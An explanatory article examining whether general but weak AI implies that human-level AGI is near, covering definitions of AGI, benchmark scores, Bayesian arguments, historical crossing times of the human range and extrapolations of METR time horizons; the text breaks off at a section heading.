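# Does AI that is general but weak mean human-level AGI is near?

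## What it means for an AI to be general but weak, and what is inferred from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do the whole range of cognitive work people do, rather than a single job. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. It spread among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov.

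Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, made the contrast harder to draw. A single model will attempt nearly any task a person can put into words, but will do many of those tasks worse than a competent person. Some people take this broad but weak AI as a sign that human-level AGI is close, meaning a system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Others think reaching that level could take decades, and still others think AGI is already here. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a surprising amount of the disagreement comes from differences in what people mean by their terms.

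### Breadth and depth

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems on a grid by breadth (how many kinds of task they can do) and depth (how well they do them). Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Depth has five grades above "no AI", each defined by comparison with people.

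| Grade | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
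| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system's grade is the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI must therefore match the median skilled adult on most cognitive work, and may still be superhuman at some of it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they graded these systems as Emerging overall.

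Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count towards "most" and what proportion of them a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. They proposed five degrees of generality, set by the range of tasks an agent has mastered. If generality comes in degrees, a general but weak system may need to master a wider range of tasks, as well as perform better, to reach human-level AGI. A grid with two columns encourages the thought that only better performance is needed.

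### Where the weakness lies

A single cell in a grid also doesn't show which abilities lower a system's rating. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on each ability separately. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

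The total score doubled, but the scores for three of the ten abilities did not change. Long-term memory storage, the ability to take in something new and keep it, stayed at 0 out of 10, retrieval of stored knowledge at 4, and speed at 3. Mathematics rose from 4 to 10, and auditory processing from 0 to 6.

The total is an arithmetic mean, so, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, a strength makes up for a weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain new information across sessions can count as generally intelligent at all, whatever it scores elsewhere. The choice of average also changes how close to AGI a system appears. The arithmetic mean puts GPT-5 more than halfway there. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives it zero because one of the scores is zero.

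Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system on ten cognitive faculties, compare it on each with a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school, and report the ten percentiles separately as a profile. They expect a system that is significantly weak in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

Systems of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5 but still uneven. In mathematics they have passed the best humans on some problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions among recent results OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an outside force. An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof. GPT-6 Astra, the public model of September 2026, then helped formalize and verify it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which also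 collects Astra's test results. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society gives no human scores for those last two tests, so the results show that Astra fails at a good deal of practical work, but not how it compares with an office worker.

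ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, offers a closer comparison with people. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6% when the test software preserved its earlier reasoning between requests, but 62.7% when Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep.

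Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent researchers and benchmark makers who think heavy prompt optimization explains Astra's record scores. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the model impressive. He expects it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. If he is right, "weak" is a poor description of the model's best abilities but a fair one of its performance on a whole job, which usually requires its worse abilities too.

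### The inference and its two readings

Written out, the reasoning from broad but weak AI to a short wait goes like this:

1. AI systems exist that can attempt most kinds of cognitive task, though they do many of them worse than a competent human.
2. Such systems are more likely to exist by now if human-level AGI is near than if it is far off.
3. Such systems also speed up the making of better ones, because they do part of the work of AI research and because their sales pay for more of it.
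4. So human-level AGI is nearer than we would have thought without having seen them, and will arrive earlier than it would have without their help.
5. So the wait for human-level AGI is short.

The second premise treats general but weak AI as evidence that human-level AGI is near, rather than as a cause of it. Similarly, a sailor who sees gulls has reason to think that land is near, and the strength of that reason depends on how far out to sea gulls fly. General but weak AI is strong evidence only if such systems tend to appear shortly before human-level ones, and nobody has a record of earlier cases to check.

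The third premise gives a causal reading, in which general but weak AI speeds up the research that leads to human-level AGI, much as a half-built railway speeds up its own construction by carrying rails to the end of the line and earning fares to fund the work. The speed of the work doesn't show how much of it is left. Someone could doubt that AI helps much with research and still take its breadth as a sign that human-level AGI is near, or the reverse.

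Three terms describe where the help would come in, namely training, computing power and algorithmic improvement. Training a model means running large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing the numbers to improve the network's outputs. More computing power allows a bigger network, more training, or more time working on each problem after training. An algorithmic improvement is a change of method that achieves the same ability with less computing power.

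Genewein and colleagues put rough rates on these. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has risen about threefold a year, with some estimates nearer sixfold. The factors multiply into a growth rate for what the field calls effective compute:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. AI that helps researchers would raise the third factor, and perhaps the first through better chips, while AI that earns money would raise the second. Better models would then help and earn more, and the loop would repeat. Genewein and colleagues think such a loop could in principle make growth faster than exponential, but add that in finite systems frictions usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before anything becomes infinite. The rate at which growth in effective compute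 translates into ability is also unknown. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year produces only one step a year.

Even if human-level AGI is nearer, neither reading is enough to show that it is near. Suppose AI help doubles the pace of all the remaining work. Ten years' work at the old pace then takes five, and sixty years' work takes thirty. Human-level AGI is near only in the first case, so a separate estimate of the remaining work is needed. A forecast that extends the recent trend in AI progress already includes AI's contribution to that trend, so it can add only further speed-up without double counting.

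### How much depends on the definition of AGI

By some definitions, AGI already exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of that year were the first true examples of AGI. Those models could deal with any topic people had written about, switch between very different tasks, handle images as well as text, converse in dozens of languages, and pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered this generality, and treated the models' many errors as a separate matter. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable beside its successors but was still a general-purpose computer.

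Morris and colleagues replied that generality is crucial but has to come with performance, so a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough at either. The two sides hardly disagree about the machines, since both describe the same models and the same errors. The ENIAC comparison is poor support for the claim that human-level AGI is near, because ENIAC was already general in 1945 and computers took decades more to reach today's speed and reliability.

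People continue to make the claim in newer forms. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who conclude that present systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought it had. The AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which Morris and colleagues place at Exceptional, three grades above where they put the models of 2023. ARC Prize instead requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

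Forecasts inherit the problem. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put a question to forecasters on the website Metaculus that looks like a question about broad but weak AI. What settles it is a list of four tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person, which a single system must pass:

- a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell programs from people in conversation;
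- a score of 90% or more on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to;
- a score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in the training data;
- mastery of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, reaching all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

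The system must also be unified enough to explain an exam answer or report on its progress in the game, which excludes a bundle of specialist programs. It doesn't have to be able to do office work, so a system that passed all four tests might still be a poor accountant. A system that proves new theorems could fail to qualify because its training data included too many old SAT papers. Metaculus has a separate question for a fully general system, and in October 2025 the central estimates for the two questions were more than five years apart.

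Surveys of experts show a wider gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires that people put the machines to work. Agreeing on terms would not end the argument, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

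Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI on the site Planned Obsolescence, has noticed that even people who worry little about AI catastrophe now often expect AGI within ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them combine very short timelines to AGI with very long timelines to "AI transforming the real world". Cotra prefers to measure that transformation by progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Some people expect centuries' worth within months once AI has sped up its own development, and others expect a modest gain or none. Because "AGI" is loosely defined, two people can give the same date for it and disagree about nearly everything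 that follows. Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines, a year or two, tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind.

A weak definition of human-level AGI can make any timeline short by leaving the hard part until after the milestone. The definition given at the start, nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans, requires the hard part to be solved first. It is stricter than the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who measure the abilities of a well-educated adult and leave out specialised professional know-how, so a system could score 100% on their scale and still be a worse lawyer than most lawyers.

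### What has to be true

With that target fixed, the evidential reading supports a short wait only if:

- broad but weak systems tend to appear shortly before human-level ones, and not at an early stage of a long climb;
- the measured rise in ability continues up to the human level, and the measurements track real work, including the abilities that have hardly moved.

The causal reading needs more:

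- AI that is worse than human researchers can still raise the pace of research as a whole, and not only the speed of single tasks;
- it is already doing so, by an amount that somebody can measure;
- each gain makes the next one easier to get, or at least not so much harder that the acceleration dies out;
- computing power, data and the time that experiments take do not hold the whole process to its old pace;
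- sales of weak AI pay for investment that would not otherwise have happened;
- the abilities still missing are of a kind that faster research of the present sort can supply.

The wait for human-level AGI will be short, rather than just shorter, only if the speed-up is large relative to the progress still needed and exceeds what existing forecasts already include.

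## What the existence of a weak general system says about the distance left

People who take broad but weak AI as a sign that human-level AGI is near tend to rely on one of two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. One is that generality was the hard part, so only scaling and refinement remain. The other is that human minds, from the least to the most intelligent, span a small part of the range of possible intelligence, so a system that has reached the bottom of the human range will soon reach the top.

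### The argument that generality was the hard part

For most of the history of AI, each program did one job. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold and notes that people trained each one for a particular purpose. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig explain that this approach was slow because much of the hard engineering on a narrow system went into collecting and labelling examples of its one task. They see a real discontinuity between narrow systems and large language models, which can take on tasks their designers never thought of.

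On one view, a general system improves steadily as it gets bigger, with no further threshold to cross before human-level AGI. On a test of five-digit arithmetic, models appear to improve suddenly, because small ones get every answer wrong and those above a certain size get most of them right. But if the test also includes shorter sums and gives credit for partly correct answers, scores rise gradually with model size.

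Staff of the AI company Conjecture went further in their early 2023 essay *AGI in sight*. They argued that general AIs already existed and just weren't powerful enough yet, and they could think of no obstacle that would survive six months of serious effort. One commenter offered to bet that ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences could name more than ten obstacles that would take longer. The six-month estimate now looks too optimistic, since in late 2025 GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

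Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, give a more careful version of the argument. They sort the remaining work into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and "paradigm shifts" as large as the transformer, the network design behind present language models. They think ordinary engineering will probably close every gap except continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even this optimistic account therefore requires a breakthrough beyond scaling and refinement, and its dates depend on how long that breakthrough takes.

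Generality took a long time to arrive, but that may be because it required the web and fast enough chips. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, points out in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that the first language models got their breadth from the public web, which contains text on a huge range of topics. If broad data produced broad models, we can't infer much from the arrival of generality about how hard it will be to get from there to human-level AGI.

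Researchers also disagree about which part is hardest. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who called reliability possibly the hardest challenge for deep learning. A commenter on *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a sceptical blog post, thought the hardest part would plausibly be getting one system to coordinate many separate skills. The commenter's example of a task that would need AGI was a corporate executive's entire job, including planning and meetings. Language models do combine many skills, but this supports the argument less than it seems to, because combining skills well enough to do that job is much harder than attempting each one.

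### The narrow range of human intelligence

In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, draws intelligence as a line. From left to right, it shows a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and, just past him, Einstein, then continues a long way to the right. Yudkowsky thinks we exaggerate the distance between the village idiot and Einstein because other humans are the only minds we deal with socially. Both brains have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Einstein's is at most a slightly tuned version of the same design, while a chimp's differs far more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

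Yudkowsky's essay compares brain designs and doesn't discuss how long AI would take to get from one point to the other. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes how some people go further and infer that, because human brains are so alike, little engineering separates a dull AI from a brilliant one, and AI will shoot through the human range. AI Impacts, a research project that collects historical evidence on AI progress, doesn't think this follows. Breaking a random piece of a machine will often make it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random piece would improve it. Differences in human ability may largely come from such damage, because harmful mutations enter the population in every generation. People would then differ in ability however hard it was to improve on the best of them. Brain-dead people often have much the same brain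 architecture as healthy people, but nobody would conclude that an AI at the level of a brain-dead person is nearly at the level of a healthy one.

AI Impacts also doubts that the human range is narrow when we measure what people can do. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Most of these scientists and students were probably above average. But training and motivation explain some of the spread, so it doesn't reflect differences in intelligence alone.

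Today's systems also don't fit at any single point on the line between the village idiot and Einstein, because the same model can prove new theorems but fail at a good deal of routine office work. The claim that a system at the village idiot's level will soon reach Einstein's therefore has to hold separately for each ability, and some abilities may still be well below the village idiot's.

### How far the observation should move us

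A worked example can show how much either argument could shift our estimate of the distance left. Suppose that before seeing any general systems, we gave a 30% probability to a short gap, where little work separates today's AI from human-level AGI, and 70% to a long gap, where a great deal of work remains.

Now we learn that a weak general system exists. Say that the chance of having one by now is 0.6 if the gap is short and 0.3 if it is long. (The first number is below 1 because generality might have come last, for instance from joining up many strong specialist programs.) Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of a short gap:

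(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46

The observation takes us from 30% to about 46%. That's a substantial change, but a long gap is still slightly more likely than a short one. Suppose instead that worlds with a long gap produce weak general systems just as often, with a chance of 0.6:

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30

How much we learn depends on the ratio of the two chances. In the first case the ratio is 2. In the second it is 1, so we have learned nothing. To move from 30% to 90%, we would need a ratio of 21.

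Nobody can measure this ratio, but the arguments above bear on it. If generality was the hard part, worlds where human-level AGI is far off would mostly still lack general systems, and the ratio would be high. If breadth came from the web, any world with a large web and fast chips would have general systems, however much work remained to reach human level, and the ratio would be close to 1. The starting figure also has to predate ChatGPT and its successors, because someone whose 30% already reflects them would be counting them twice.

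A sceptic's starting figure would be much lower. *Thoughts on short timelines* put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%. A ratio of 2 would raise 2% to just under 4%. But the post also gave a reason to use a higher ratio. It argued that if AGI were near, there would be constant ground-breaking results, such as a system that played many games well after training on only one. A sceptic who accepts this argument must count such transfer as evidence for short timelines. It's debatable whether it has appeared. A language model that has read about thousands of games hasn't learned one and transferred the skill to the rest. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 come closer.

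Forecasters seem to expect a fairly short gap, though their estimates are hard to reconcile. In a 2026 snapshot of Metaculus questions, the central estimate for the first "weakly general" AI, which must pass the four tests described earlier, was September 2027. The estimate for the first general AI was November 2030, about three years later. A smaller group, answering a separate question, gave a central estimate of 28 months from weak AGI to *superintelligent* AI. Taken together, these estimates put superintelligence in early 2030, before general AI. The interval around the 28 months ran from about 8 months to nearly ten years, which better reflects how uncertain the timing is.

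### How long programs took to cross the human range

Chess programs took about 50 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, which is evidence that the human range isn't narrow in the sense that matters for AI development. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures this progress with Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another. A beginner has about 800 points and an average player about 1,500. The first complete chess program, in 1957, seems to have played at about 800, although the source for that rating is unclear. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any human had achieved. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but a player can win one match without being the stronger player overall.

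The table lists chess alongside four other cases. The dates for Go come from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), those for draughts from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and those for the computer game StarCraft from Korzekwa (2020). The dates for image recognition come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which covers a test of sorting photographs into categories.

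| Task | Reached beginner level | Passed the best human benchmark | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Progress in chess was nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture. Programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, then took half a century to reach champion level. Image recognition fits the picture much better. Programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to pass a trained one.

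The image-recognition range was short, however. The lower end, 81%, was the median score of five people, the researchers and some friends. The upper end, about 95%, was the score of the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody spends a lifetime sorting photographs for ImageNet, so this range has no equivalent of a chess champion. Crossing even a small part of a range can also take a long time. According to AI Impacts' *Articles by Aysja Johnson*, programs that detect diabetic eye disease started just below the level of human experts and needed about ten years to reach it.

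The crossings in the table get shorter as the starting dates get later, but this pattern is an unreliable basis for extrapolation because it partly reflects how the list was made. AI Impacts compiled the list in 2020, so a slow crossing that began in 2000 would not have finished in time to be included. Robot manipulation is one of the unfinished cases. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that twenty years of work on grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level.

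Self-driving cars give a different reason for caution, because they were impressive long before they were useful. In 2007, several driverless cars completed a course of about 60 miles through mock city streets in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects some of the predictions that followed. *Business Insider* predicted in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. Neither prediction came true. Waymo opened a taxi service with no human driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, thirteen years after the competition, and for several years afterwards such services covered only parts of a few cities.

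Rare events caused much of the delay in self-driving cars. Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, quote the writer Ted Chiang's example of a car that has trained on millions of miles of driving and still crashes into an overturned truck, because its training data contained few overturned trucks. Developers also can't find out which rare events matter until their cars drive well enough to encounter them, so early success makes the remaining work look smaller than it is. Sutskever said in a 2023 interview that optimistic people working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take, and gave self-driving cars as an example.

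### Whether narrow programs are a fair comparison

These histories show that AI does not always pass quickly through the human range. They are weaker evidence about general systems, partly because most of the well-documented cases are games. People study chess and Go for decades, which widens the gap in skill between a beginner and a champion. AI Impacts suggests that general intelligence may differ because training has less effect on it.

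The way AI improves has also changed. For most of the period in the table, small teams improved game programs, and each program had to justify its own cost. A general model gets far more money and computing power because every task it can do helps justify the cost. AI Impacts accepts that past crossing times are less informative if progress comes from a substantially different source, and gives self-improving AI as an example.

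Mathematics is the best evidence that a general system can improve quickly. Morris and colleagues graded the leading models as only "Emerging" in mathematics in September 2023, and three years later an OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof. This advance took about as long as the one in image recognition and covered a far wider range of skill. But a computer can check answers in mathematics, which makes training and testing easier than in most kinds of work.

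A chess program only has to play better chess than any human, but human-level AGI has to match skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Suppose a system has ten abilities, and nine take three years to cross the human range while the tenth takes thirty. Its average performance will look excellent after three years, but human-level AGI will still take thirty. Fast progress in most abilities therefore means a short wait only if the slow ones are few and people can do without them, or if progress in one ability also improves the others.

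### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it was a mistake even to talk about "the distance left". He called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that the earliest programs put the field on a continuum that ends in AI, so that every improvement counts as progress towards the end. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but only until it reaches the top of the tree, and climbing better only gets it there sooner.

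Mitchell's version concerns the step from narrow to general intelligence. People described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards something more general, but Mitchell argues that success in a narrow area gives no reason to think so. Dreyfus and Mitchell both see common sense as the unexpected obstacle. Mitchell can point to many failed predictions. In 1960, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years.

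Broad but weak AI partly escapes Mitchell's objection, because it isn't narrow. It doesn't escape Dreyfus's objection, because a general system could also be near the limit of what its approach can achieve. Bergstrom and West apply Dreyfus's objection to language models. They complain that enthusiasts answer every fault with the assurance that the models "will only get better", and the first fault they list is mathematics. The enthusiasts turned out to be right about mathematics. Past improvement didn't guarantee that result, but a sceptic who names a particular barrier can also be wrong about where it is.

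The best reply to Dreyfus is that more computing power and better training have made general language models better at many things at once. Khoja and Hiscott call this "a tide that lifts many boats". Progress in chess, by contrast, did little for Go, where programs took another eleven years to pass the best humans. Between GPT-4o, from May 2024, and GPT-5, from August 2025, the score on a set of spatial reasoning tasks rose from 43.8% to 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%, and the score on a test of remembering a layout while navigating rose from 38.8% to 59.7%.

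If the inputs really are shared, the reply shows that many different abilities improve together, and that some of them reach the human level and go beyond it. Dreyfus would not have granted that much. The reply doesn't show that every ability improves this way. When Khoja and Hiscott wrote, the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. The reply also doesn't establish how fast the system will reach the human level overall, which depends on how the measured trends continue.

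Ng gives a reason to doubt that the inputs are shared as fully as the reply assumes. Companies have used nearly all the open text on the web, so they now improve a model at a particular subject by finding or generating data about it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments in which it can practise. If many scores rise together because developers work on each one separately, a task no developer has worked on may not improve. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a related point about MuZero, a DeepMind program that could play 57 Atari games but would have been unable to play a 58th. Ng accepts that language models generalise to some extent and expects rapid progress from piecemeal work, but also expects "many more years of hard work".

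The most informative tasks are therefore those that nobody has prepared a model for. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to such a test so far. Astra's score on it is strong evidence for a common path only if the skill came from general training rather than prompt optimization.

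## Extrapolating the measured rise in ability to the human level

Elo ratings can track the progress of chess programs over fifty years, but they measure only chess ability. Because language models can attempt programming, mathematics and research, researchers can score successive models on the same varied set of tasks, fit a curve to the results and extend it. If they can also say where human-level AGI lies on the curve, they can estimate when AI will reach it.

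Extrapolating to the human level is hard mainly because it needs a long enough scale. On a typical benchmark, early models score near zero and the best models score near 100% a few years later, after which the benchmark can't measure further progress. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AIs in 2035, because tests hard enough for those AIs don't exist yet. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, addressed this problem by measuring the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called the result "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

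### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked it out in five steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, a person needs three seconds to pick out which of four files is a shell script. The longest takes about 30 hours.
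2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where there was no usable timing.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length.
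5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in brackets is 1, so p is one half.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then complete 80% of tasks that take a person 3.2 hours, about 92% of one-hour tasks, and 12% of tasks that take a working month.

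The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 16 hours. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% figure averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed at another third.

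### The trend and where it leads

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set to 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

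Results since then have favoured the faster rates. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in mid-January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

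Suppose, then, that the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026. The wait until it reaches some longer target is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / 16 hours)

A work-month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away. Requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings, because we then start from 3.2 hours instead of 16.

| Target | Success required | Doublings | At 4.3 months each | At 7 months each |
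|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 50% | 3.4 | 15 months (July 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| Work-month | 80% | 5.7 | 25 months (May 2028) | 40 months (August 2029) |
| Work-year | 50% | 7.0 | 30 months (October 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
| Work-year | 80% | 9.3 | 40 months (August 2029) | 65 months (September 2031) |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that by mid-2029 AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month of work. Even the slow rate now gives a date more than a year earlier, because the length of tasks AI can complete has since grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months.

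The dates change surprisingly little if the estimate of the current level is wrong. If the true horizon in April 2026 was ten times shorter, every date would be 3.3 doublings later, which is 14 months at the fast rate and 23 months at the slow one. An error in the rate shifts the dates more, and the shift grows with the distance to the target. With the 89-day doubling time, AI would reach a 50% horizon of one work-year in December 2027, about two and a half years earlier than at the slow rate.

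All of these rates already include AI's past help with AI research.

### What length of task counts as human-level

The table gives dates for task lengths, but which length amounts to human-level AGI is a matter of judgment. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, partly because new employees often become useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as an employee does. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries if it outperformed most knowledgeable people who had a month to do a task. But Ngo meant tasks of any kind, not just the software tasks that METR measures.

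The forecast also depends on whose month of work the AI has to match. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, as a contractor would be. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. At those ratios, a maintainer could do a contractor's month of work in 9 to 33 hours. To reach a maintainer's month, the horizon would have to double another 2.3 to 4.2 times, which would take 10 to 18 months at the fast rate and 16 to 29 months at the slow one.

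Another argument is that the exponential trend underestimates progress, because people fail at long tasks too. If a model is ahead of people on short tasks and its success rate falls no faster with task length than theirs, it will be ahead at every length, and its horizon relative to people will be infinite. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers it plausible that this horizon could become infinite at a finite date, but concedes that the trend behind the idea is noisy and prefers to extrapolate the ordinary horizon. Kwa and colleagues also accept that an AGI could have an infinite horizon. If so, the last few doublings might come much faster, and a target of a work-year would be needlessly strict.

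### Whether software tasks stand for other work

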